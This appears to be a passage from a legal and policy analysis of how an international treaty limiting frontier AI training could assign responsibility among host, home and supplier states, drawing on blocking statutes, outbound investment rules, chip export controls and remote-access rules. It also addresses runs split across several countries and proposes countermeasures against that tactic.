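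The European Union adopted a blocking statute in 1996 against American laws on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU companies to comply with the listed laws unless the European Commission gives permission. It also bars EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws and lets companies sue for their losses. The EU added more American sanctions on Iran to the list in 2018, when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

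The EU statute applies to companies based on where they are incorporated. It treats an American group's German subsidiary as an EU company, so it both protects and binds the subsidiary, but it does not cover the same group's German branch. An American bank with both could have to ignore the sanctions at its subsidiary and obey them at its branch.

Blocking statutes have been weak in practice. Many large European companies, including the oil company Total, left Iran in 2018 because they had more to lose in the United States. In 2021, in a case about an Iranian bank's telephone contracts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the ban on complying with American sanctions applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to act. But it told national courts to consider whether enforcing the ban would cause the company disproportionate losses.

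A blocking statute could forbid DeepMind's English company from obeying an American ban on training, but it could not make Google provide the money or chips. The company would also find it easier than Sensor did to avoid breaking either country's law. Sensor had a contract to deliver equipment, so it had to disobey one government or the other. Few states are likely to require a company to train a frontier model, and a laboratory could decide for its own commercial reasons not to train one.

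### When a state may look past the subsidiary

International law sometimes lets a state ignore the separation between a parent and its subsidiary, which lawyers call lifting or piercing the corporate veil. In the Barcelona Traction judgment, the International Court of Justice said that national courts do this to deal with fraud, protect creditors or buyers, and stop companies from evading legal duties. It added that the practice could play a similar role in international law.

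The evasion exception would be strongest against a shell company. If a developer in a renouncing state set up a Gulf subsidiary with no staff, gave it a cluster and trained a forbidden model through it, the home state could argue that the subsidiary existed only to avoid the ban.

The exception fits DeepMind poorly. It was a working British company for more than three years before Google bought it, and it has hundreds of researchers and managers of its own. If the United States promised to give up frontier AI, it would struggle to argue that DeepMind was a device for avoiding a promise made years later. A home state that wants jurisdiction over a real business abroad needs a better method than lifting the corporate veil.

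### Binding the parent

The home state can regulate the parent, which is its own national, instead of the subsidiary. The United States was already doing this at the time of the Fruehauf case. Corcoran notes that the country claimed authority over the foreign companies but apparently had not yet tried to use that authority directly, preferring to act against their American shareholders.

This method is legally stronger because the home state commands only its own company and punishes it only at home. The political objection remains, because the effect on the subsidiary may be the same. Fruehauf-France's French directors went to court even though the company's instructions came from its parent in Detroit.

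The clearest modern version is the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), which since January 2, 2025 has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. American companies and their foreign branches must obey the rule. An American company also has duties concerning any "controlled foreign entity", broadly a foreign company in which it holds more than half of the votes or more than half of the voting power on the board.

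The parent has a strict duty to notify the Treasury if such a company makes an investment that the rule requires Americans to report. If the rule forbids Americans from making the investment, the parent must take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" it. The Treasury considers whether the parent has used its shareholder rights, made compliance agreements with the subsidiary, trained staff and audited the results. In effect, the rule gives a company a duty of due diligence much like one a treaty might place on a state.

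Under the rule, an American must report an investment in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule bans the investment if training took more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for a system trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also bans investment in systems for some military and surveillance uses, whatever the size of the training run. These limits apply to the company receiving the money, so the rule does not stop an American group's own subsidiary from training a large model in London.

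The first penalty shows that the method can work without help from the subsidiary's government. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund belonging to the American company Amidi invested about $92,478 in a Shanghai robotics and AI company in April 2025, and Amidi did not report it. The Treasury fined Amidi more than twice the amount of the investment and did not need to act against the fund in China. Amidi had only failed to file a notice, however, and nobody has yet tested how much a parent must do to prevent a forbidden investment.

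The thresholds may soon disappear, because on October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed rules that would ban American investment in Chinese companies developing any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). The proposal's term for an AI system is "super intelligence system". Comments are due by December 7, and Congress has required a final rule by March 13, 2027. Until then the present rule remains in force.

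In Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Goujon and Bouchaud attribute the change to the speed of AI progress, which has made it hard to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. An AI treaty with a fixed FLOP limit would face the same difficulty. Because the treaty could not solve this by banning every AI system, it would need a way to revise the limit.

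A treaty could borrow the duty on parent companies. If the United States renounced frontier AI, it could require Alphabet to take all reasonable steps to stop companies it controls from training above the limit. Alphabet would have no good excuse for failing, since it can replace DeepMind's directors, cut DeepMind's budget and end DeepMind's access to Google's chips.

The duty applies only to parent companies, with respect to their subsidiaries, so it would not help a Britain that had renounced frontier training, because Alphabet is not a British company. Britain would have to rely on its authority over the English subsidiary and over individuals. The American rule also bars American officers and directors of foreign companies from knowingly directing a forbidden investment. Britain could similarly forbid British executives to approve a frontier run, whichever company carried it out. Under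 the American rule, though, executives comply if they withdraw from the decision and let colleagues make it. A British rule with that exception would change who approved the run but might not stop it.

### Manus and the limits of moving away

A group can also try to change its home country. Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it presented itself as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

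Beijing then blocked the sale on national security grounds, even though the seller was by then based in Singapore and the buyer was American. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta cut Manus off from its internal systems in June. That month, early investors including the Chinese company Tencent were planning to buy Manus back, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By August, Manus was returning to independent operations, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

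Registering in Singapore did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, but the episode does not prove that China considered Manus a Chinese company in law. A government can also claim authority over technology developed on its territory, or over founders who are its citizens. Beijing had practical influence too, because Manus had Chinese investors and Meta sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese companies.

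Goujon and Bouchaud say that the US Treasury also struggled to justify reviewing an American fund's investment in Manus once the company had left China. They think this is why the proposed rule widens the meaning of "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries out its main activities, wherever its formal headquarters are. The proposal would also cover companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract.

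The Manus case is weak evidence about training because the company mainly built a product on top of other developers' models. Unwinding a public sale is also easier than stopping a company from training in secret. But the case suggests which changes a government would accept as a real departure.

A company can escape an incorporation test with paperwork alone. Google could assign a training run to Google LLC instead of the English company, and a Chinese group could register a new subsidiary in any country that had not renounced anything. Under a real-seat test, the company would have to move the people who make its decisions, which is more expensive and may drive away some of its best staff. A parent could escape a majority-ownership test by reducing its stake to 49 percent and keeping its influence through contracts. Under a control test, inspectors would catch that arrangement if they could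 see the contracts.

An American developer's top company could also reincorporate in the Gulf. A duty that covered only parents incorporated in the United States would then no longer apply to it, even if the same executives still ran the group from California. The treaty could prevent this by treating a company as a national of every state where it is incorporated, has its real seat or has its controlling parent. Google DeepMind's English company would then have both Britain and the United States as home states. If both states had renounced frontier AI, both would forbid the same run. If only one had, the other could still object, as the Europeans did in 1982.

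## How do export controls divide responsibility between states?

A developer can change its nationality with paperwork, but it still needs advanced chips, which only a few countries supply. Export controls require a company to get its government's permission, usually a license, before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Alongside the host and home states, they also give a role to the supplier state, which is the state the chips came from or whose technology was used to make them.

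In most export control systems, the supplier state decides whether to allow a transfer, and the recipient promises how it will use the goods. If a treaty requires the supplier to obtain certain promises and the supplier ships the goods without them, the supplier breaks its own obligation, even if the recipient never misuses the goods. The best-developed system of this kind covers nuclear trade.

### Nuclear suppliers

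Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material will be under safeguards. This duty binds every supplier that belongs to the treaty, including Germany, Japan and the United States.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed how much depends on the wording of a recipient's promise. Canada had supplied a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully, but there were no international inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in a nuclear device and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation, but India already had the plutonium.

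The main suppliers responded by agreeing on common guidelines, which they published in 1978. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Before a member exports anything on the group's "trigger list", the recipient's government should formally promise not to use it for any nuclear explosive device, which rules out India's argument. The recipient must also protect the goods against theft. If it passes them on, it must obtain the same promises from the next recipient, and transfers of the most sensitive items also require the original supplier's consent.

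Since 1992 the guidelines have also required inspections of all the recipient's nuclear material, not just the imported part. A separate list covers goods that also have non-nuclear uses, such as precise machine tools. The buyer states what it will use these goods for and where, and the supplier should refuse if the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and the members can make exceptions. In 2008, after heavy American pressure, they agreed to allow nuclear trade with India even though the country has nuclear weapons and does not accept inspections of all its facilities.

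A supplier that has met these conditions is not normally responsible for what happens afterward. If the recipient breaks its promise, the recipient is at fault, and the supplier can stop deliveries or ask for its goods back. The main exception in general international law is for a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act, but only if the act would also be wrongful for the state that helped. So a country that had renounced nothing would probably not be responsible under that rule if it shipped chips to a renouncing government, even if it knew the government would use them for a forbidden training run. An AI treaty would need its own clause on supply to cover that case.

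Article III.2 covers both nuclear material and the equipment used to make it. In AI, the nearest equivalents are a model's weights and the chips used to train it. A clause that covered only chips would let a supplier state train a model at home and send the weights to a renouncing state.

### How American law follows a chip

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. Whether a transaction needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its user and its purpose. The EAR apply only if the transaction has a connection to the United States, and several kinds of connection qualify.

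The simplest basis for jurisdiction is an item's location or origin. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods in the United States, even those only passing through, and American-made goods anywhere. If a Dubai company sells an American server to a buyer in Kenya, the sale is a "reexport". If it transfers the server to another company in Dubai, that is an "in-country transfer". Either can require an American license even though neither party is American.

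A foreign-made product can also come under the EAR because of its American parts. In most cases, the controlled parts must make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to a country under a strict embargo. A $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts would need no license on this ground for most destinations but could need one for Iran. For some products, including many with advanced chips, there is no minimum.

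A product with no American parts can still be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on them. The United States used this rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. Taiwan's TSMC, which made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei because TSMC's factories used American equipment. The rule also matters for Nvidia, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and many never pass through the United States.

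BIS applies the rule broadly. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS has said that three of Huawei's AI chips are probably under American jurisdiction because their makers very likely used American technology, software or machinery. Anyone who deals in those chips may need a license, whatever their nationality.

Export controls can also apply because of who does the work. "US persons" need a license to support certain military and weapons activities abroad. Under this rule, the term covers American citizens, permanent residents, companies incorporated in the United States, their foreign branches and anyone in the country. It excludes foreign subsidiaries of American companies but includes their American employees. Since October 2022, the license requirement has also covered help with advanced chipmaking in China. The Dutch company ASML responded by telling its American employees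 to stop servicing customers there.

An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a laboratory in California shows controlled chip designs to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, American law treats this as an export to China, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident or has certain other protected status.

The claims based on parts and technology are legally the weakest, since no settled rule of international law lets a state regulate foreigners because they hold its goods. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, the European Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality. The United States can answer that buyers accept its conditions when they buy. Companies comply mostly because BIS can put them on its Entity List and cut them off from American technology.

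BIS still needs the host government's cooperation to inspect goods abroad. Under a policy it adopted in 2022, BIS can restrict exports to a company if the host government prevents an inspection there for long enough. The company may then lose its supply because of the government's actions.

### Rules that follow people

American rules on nuclear assistance, known as Part 810 after their place in the federal code, are based on jurisdiction over people rather than goods. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone under American jurisdiction to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) abroad without authorization, and Part 810 sets out how to get it. The rules cover technology, technical advice and other services, and extend to work by subsidiaries and contractors under an American company's direction or control.

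Part 810 gives general approval to some assistance to listed countries. More sensitive work, such as anything involving enrichment, needs specific approval from the Secretary of Energy, and the recipient's government must normally promise to use the assistance peacefully and not pass it on. Part 810 therefore divides responsibility between supplier and recipient in the same way, even if nobody ships any equipment.

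People who break these rules can go to prison. Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an engineer and naturalized American citizen, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company design and make reactor components. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to violate the Atomic Energy Act and received a two-year sentence.

The European Union bases similar rules on residence and place of establishment instead of nationality. Its 2021 dual-use regulation covers technical assistance given from the EU to another country, and assistance that an EU resident or EU-established company gives while abroad. But a provider needs a license only if it knows, or the authorities have warned it, that the assistance is for certain uses, mainly weapons of mass destruction and some military purposes. The rules on brokering, which cover arranging sales between two countries outside the EU,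 apply to brokers who work from EU territory.

Britain's controls on arranging sales of a few especially dangerous goods, including cluster munitions and small arms, apply to British nationals and companies anywhere in the world. For most other military goods, the controls apply only to what people do in Britain. Britain also restricts technical assistance to foreign programs for weapons of mass destruction.

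China's Export Control Law of 2020 uses both territory and nationality. It covers goods that leave China and controlled items that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners. In October 2025 China announced rules much like the American ones, under which some foreign products would need a Chinese license if they contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It also said Chinese people and companies would need permission to help with rare-earth mining and processing abroad. It suspended both measures in November during a trade truce with the United States.

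The rules on people matter more for a renouncing state, because a company that rents chips abroad may have nothing to ship. A rule like Part 810 would still cover the company's engineers, money and technical help. The EU's version would be less useful because its list of forbidden uses does not include training a large civilian model.

### Why renting a chip is not plainly an export

A developer in China could rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its code and data there, train a model, and download the weights. No chip would cross a border after the cluster arrived in Malaysia, and the operator might not give the developer any technology.

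In a letter answering a company's questions, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) concluded that supplying computing power is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider would be exporting only if it also sent something controlled, such as software or instructions that were not public. BIS also concluded that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

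The letter also addressed foreign customers who export data that the provider's computers produced. The provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. But the customer cannot be the exporter either, because American rules define an exporter as someone in the United States. On that reasoning, a foreign developer could train a model in Virginia and download the weights without anyone clearly being the exporter. BIS was answering a question about storing data and running customers' programs, so the letter is weak authority for AI training, but it was the main guidance for years.

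The letter left one restriction in place. A service outside the EAR can still break the rules on US persons if the provider knows that the service will directly assist certain weapons programs. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such assistance is highly probable.

BIS (2014) issued another opinion on the subject, this one about customers who use software online without downloading it. DeButts (2014) counted three such opinions by then. Together, they meant that a cloud company did not have to police transfers that its users started.

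The rules for buying chips were much stricter. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirms that exports of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China need a license even if the recipient is located elsewhere. The rule dates from November 2023 and also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would therefore need a license to buy a cluster, but it could usually rent the same chips from a Malaysian company without one.

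### Attempts to control remote access

BIS's proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. If a foreign customer used the service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer's identity and the training run to the Commerce Department.

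The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the later one, on AI, in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require reports of training runs. The earlier order, on identity checks, dates from Trump's first term and did not depend on the later one. The copy in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, collected in March 2025, was still a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed.

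In June 2026, two members of the House introduced a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A renouncing state would need more than voluntary reporting, because a provider that profits from a large customer has little reason to report that customer.

In the meantime, BIS tried to use its existing powers more broadly. In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) warned that training AI models for companies with headquarters in China might require a license. The requirement could apply to someone who exports chips to a cloud company for such training, a cloud company that starts using chips it already has for that purpose, or a US person who supports the training.

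Under the BIS statement, a person needed a license only if they knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An ordinary commercial chatbot would not meet that test. But BIS added that companies must not deliberately avoid finding out, and that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for supporting such training even if they had broken no rule.

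The much broader rule of November 2026 no longer depends on what the model is for. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop companies from using third-country data centers to get around limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is now required to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that they will go into a data center serving companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

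The rule applies once a data center provides such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, a size frontier developers have already exceeded.

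A developer might try to rent 700 H100s from each of several data centers. To prevent this, the rule adds up the computing power of sites that are networked to work as a single system. A developer could still get around the rule by using sites that are not linked this way, though training across them would be slower and harder.

The rule also covers chips that left the United States years ago. If an operator uses them for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use can itself require a license. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license.

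If they do not, they "face future export restrictions". This penalty is cautious, perhaps because BIS is more confident about withholding further chips than about punishing an operator for continuing a service. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote access contestable.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement that data centers and exporters perform "robust due diligence on their customers", which includes checking who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Using its control over the supply of AI chips, the United States has thus given foreign data centers much of the duty to check customers that it proposed for American cloud companies in 2024 but apparently never adopted.

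Renting out computing power still does not generally count as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without completely overturning it. The rule does not seem to apply to a Chinese developer that rents chips in the United States, because the license covers what happens to exported chips and those chips are never exported.

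The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, would give BIS power over remote access itself. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that under the Act BIS could require licenses for remote access and penalize violations, as it does for exports. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that this power would apply only where the use of the item poses a possible "serious risk" to American national security or foreign policy.

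The bill is not yet law. After the House vote it went to the Senate's banking committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it at the end of July as still moving through Congress. Two senators had introduced their own version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. An overly narrow definition would be a serious problem because a company could rename or restructure its service to fall outside it.

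Even if the bill passes, it would only authorize controls, and BIS would still have to decide which customers and uses need a license. The bill would be a useful model for a renouncing state because it treats access to a computer as something a government can regulate directly, wherever the customer is.

### What the Gulf buyers promised

The UAE and Saudi Arabia need American licenses for advanced chips under rules that began in 2023. For a time in 2025, the United States planned to require licenses worldwide under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework would also have controlled the weights of some advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In March 2026 it withdrew a separate draft rule for worldwide chip permits, according to Bloomberg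 Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In November 2026 it formally removed most of the framework, including the control on weights.

In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If a GB300 does about two and a half times as much work as an H100, 35,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

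The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the statement does not describe them. It says BIS was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) recommended publishing the requirements.

A White House summary of the May 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE referred to Emirati commitments to align national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 also came with a binding agreement between the companies on security and responsible use, which the two governments helped to shape. These arrangements resemble nuclear assurances, except that outsiders cannot read most of the terms.

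A state can make its export conditions public, as the United States did in January 2026 for sales of certain chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test the chips before each shipment leaves the United States.

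Applicants must also list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. This Federal Register rule shows that a government can publish detailed terms for remote access without revealing a particular buyer's security arrangements.

The Gulf licenses may contain similar terms, but nobody outside the companies and governments can confirm this or whether the licenses limit the size of a training run. A limit seems unlikely, since the US government wants American developers to use the campuses and has not renounced frontier AI. If the UAE did renounce it, the other parties to the treaty could not rely on the American licenses as evidence that the UAE was complying.

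### One cluster in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an Emirati company buys 35,000 of these chips, installs them near Abu Dhabi and rents them to a series of customers. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they never enter the United States. The table shows what each government must do under the current rules.

| Event | United States | UAE | Customer's home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips leave Taiwan | Decides on a license and its conditions | Gives the assurances that Washington asks for | Nothing |
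| An American developer rents them | Monitors the license conditions | Keeps its assurances | Nothing, because the home state is the United States and has renounced nothing |
| A Chinese developer rents most of them | Decides whether to license the new use | Keeps its assurances | Nothing under American rules |
| A company from a renouncing state rents them | Monitors the license conditions | Keeps its assurances | Must stop the company only if its treaty covers companies abroad |

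The first shipment comes under American law because the chips are a direct product of American technology. The exporter needs a license because the UAE is on the list of destinations that require one. Taiwan has its own export controls and may also have to approve the shipment. If the Emirati company later sells some of the chips to Kenya, it must check whether the resale also needs American permission.

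The rule on Chinese customers does not apply when an American developer rents the cluster. If the developer sends controlled software to the Emirati operator, that is a separate export. The published rules treat the training itself the same way regardless of the size of the run.

If a Chinese developer then rents most of the cluster, the Emirati operator needs an American license for the change of use. Dealing with the developer's Dubai subsidiary would not avoid this, because the requirement depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Any Americans working for the operator would also have to consider the rules on US persons. The UAE's duties here come mainly from what it promised Washington.

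The last customer is a company from a renouncing state such as Britain, as in the Gulf case that first raised the problem. American export law treats the company like any other foreign customer with no links to China or another country under an arms embargo. Unless the license contains an unpublished limit, the operator may rent the company the whole cluster. The UAE has renounced nothing, so it has no reason to object either.

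Most entries in the table describe national law or political promises. No existing treaty requires the United States to license AI chip exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, is not binding and leaves each licensing decision to the exporting government. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires export and brokering controls, but only for items related to weapons of mass destruction.

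An AI treaty could create a supplier's duty modeled on Article III.2. Each party would promise not to supply large numbers of advanced chips to a state that had renounced frontier AI unless inspectors could check how it used them. If the United States joined the treaty and the UAE renounced frontier AI, the United States would have to withhold the chips until the UAE accepted inspections.

A serious limitation of this model is that Article III.2 covers supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states but not to the five recognized nuclear powers. An AI treaty that copied it would help uphold the promises of states that had renounced frontier AI, but it would not restrict supplies to other states. The Netherlands, for example, could renounce frontier AI and still sell chipmaking machines for factories that supply frontier developers in the United States. To prevent this, the treaty would need to ban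 helping anyone develop frontier AI, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans helping anyone develop chemical weapons. Its negotiators would then have to decide how far up the supply chain assistance begins.

If the UAE remained outside the treaty, a supplier's duty would not help with the British company either. Britain would still need its own ban on British companies training abroad, which would apply however the chips had reached Abu Dhabi.

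## Where does a training run take place when people, chips and model are in different countries?

Calling the country with the chips the host state assumes that a training run takes place where its chips are, but a treaty could choose a different place. Suppose that managers in London propose a run, and executives at the parent company in California approve the money for it. Researchers in London then start the run on chips in Virginia, and their company stores the finished model on computers in Ireland. If only Britain has renounced frontier AI, its duty depends on which of these places counts as the run's location.

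### Acts that begin in one country and end in another

Criminal courts have long dealt with similar problems, for example when someone fires a gun across a border. A state may generally claim jurisdiction over a crime that either began or was completed on its territory. The *Lotus* case was of the second kind, because the French officer's mistake had its deadly effects on a Turkish ship.

In *Treacy v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1971), an English case of the first kind, Treacy posted a letter on the Isle of Wight to a woman in West Germany, demanding money with threats. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that an English court could convict him of blackmail, because he had made the demand when he posted the letter.

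Computer hacking is a closer analogy to remote training. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies if either the hacker or the target computer was in the country. In 2001 and 2002 Gary McKinnon broke into American military computers from London, so both countries had jurisdiction. Britain refused an American request to extradite him in 2012 because of his health, and British prosecutors then decided not to charge him, so he was not tried in either country.

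By the same rule, Britain could punish the London researchers for starting a forbidden run, and the United States could apply its own law to the computation in Virginia. Ireland, where the model is stored, has a weaker claim. If the offense is training above a limit, it is complete once the chips in Virginia pass the limit, so storing the model afterward is not part of it. Ireland would have a better argument if the offense were producing a model, because saving the weights could count as the last step.

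All this concerns only what the three states may do. What Britain must do depends on the treaty.

### How Britain's duty changes with the location

| Where the treaty places the run | What Britain must do in this case | How a developer could avoid the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Nothing, because the chips are in Virginia | Rent chips outside Britain |
| The people directing the run | Stop the researchers in London | Move a small team abroad |
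| The company's decision | Stop the run if the London managers' decision counts, but not if only the approval in California does | Make the decision elsewhere |
| The finished model | Nothing, because the weights are in Ireland | Store the weights outside Britain |

The most natural place to locate a training run is where its chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. The definition does not specify a place, but computation happens on chips. Without further wording, a British promise to prevent training runs "in its territory" would therefore probably cover chips in Britain but not researchers in Britain who use chips elsewhere. A ban on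 assistance might still apply to those researchers.

The draft by Scher and colleagues partly avoids the problem by requiring each party to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from carrying out a run above the limit. If the London company is British, Britain would have to stop it even though the chips are in Virginia. But under the draft, smaller runs need approval from inspectors who are "physically present at the training facility", which assumes that each run has only one facility.

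Placing the run where people direct it would cover the London team. This makes sense because directing a run involves much more than starting it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large run in which the team changed its plans several times. When fewer participants than expected contributed chips, the team extended the training schedule, and when progress slowed near the end, it adjusted how strongly each round of training changed the model. People who made such choices in Britain would be doing an important part of the work there. However, a team can be small and mobile, and its members may work in several countries.

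A company's decision is harder to locate. The London managers chose the run, but they could not have paid for it without the executives in California. Those executives might have approved a yearly computing budget without discussing any particular run, or met by video from four countries. The decision is still useful as evidence, because regulators can learn from board papers that a run is planned.

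The location of the finished model is the worst basis for jurisdiction under a ban on training. Ireland might have no connection with the run until it is over, and the company could copy the weights to another country within hours. A state can ban possession of such a model, but that is a separate commitment from banning training. Some training methods also keep a full copy of the model at every site during the run, so the place of storage would not identify a single country.

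A training run could also be located where the software that coordinates its chips is hosted. *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026), from the open-source software foundation CNCF, describes a test system with AI chips in Quebec and Atlanta and control software in Frankfurt. Engineers could deploy work to the other sites from Frankfurt. If a treaty used the location of the control software, Germany would be responsible for training on chips in North America. The developer could also move the software far more easily than the chips.

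The safest rule for a treaty would place a run in every country where chips carry out any part of it or people direct it. Britain would then have to stop both the London researchers and a foreign team using chips in Britain. Two states would often have a duty to stop the same run, but that is better than neither having one.

### A run split among three countries

Even a treaty whose jurisdiction depends only on chips needs a rule for training runs that use chips in several countries. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP, 20 percent over that limit.

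An Nvidia H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40 percent of that peak, or about 396 trillion operations a second, one chip performs about 3.4 x 10^19 operations a day. The whole run takes about 35,000 chip-days, so the developer could finish it in 29 days with 1,200 chips.

If the developer divides the work equally among three countries, each hosts 400 chips for 29 days and 4 x 10^23 FLOP of training. If each country counts only the training done in its own territory, none hosts a run above the limit, but the developer still trains a model that exceeds it in total.

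Each country's share would also be small enough that its government could plausibly say it had not noticed. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 400 would cost about $12.5 million, and they would use roughly half a megawatt of power.

The three sites could also work one after another. The developer could train on 400 chips in one country for 29 days, then copy the partly trained model to the next country and continue there. The run would take about three months, and the sites would not have to exchange data during training.

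A developer could not split a run of 10^27 FLOP into national shares below 10^24, because that would take more than 1,000 countries and there are only about 200. Counting compute by country would therefore mostly help developers whose runs are not far above the threshold. Counting it by data center or cloud account would be a much bigger mistake, because a developer can use as many of those as it can pay for.

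The limit should therefore apply to all the training that goes into one model, wherever and whenever it happens. Each of the three countries would then have to stop its own share because the whole run is too large. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the evasion to "structuring" in money laundering, where someone breaks up a large sum to avoid a reporting rule. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. They must also add together a customer's transactions on the same day if they know of them, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. An AI treaty could likewise require that all training for one model be added together, and make it a crime to split a run to avoid the limit.

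### How far training across distant sites has come

Splitting a run between distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results after every step. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its results with the others'. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that this often reduces communication by a factor of up to 500. They distinguish "distributed" training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which many people contribute chips without a central organization in charge.

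Distributed training is already normal at the frontier. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, though the companies have not published the distances between sites. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, using roughly 1,500 chips at each. Training ran at more than 96 percent of the speed of a single site. The three-country example needs fewer chips in total than Nvidia used.

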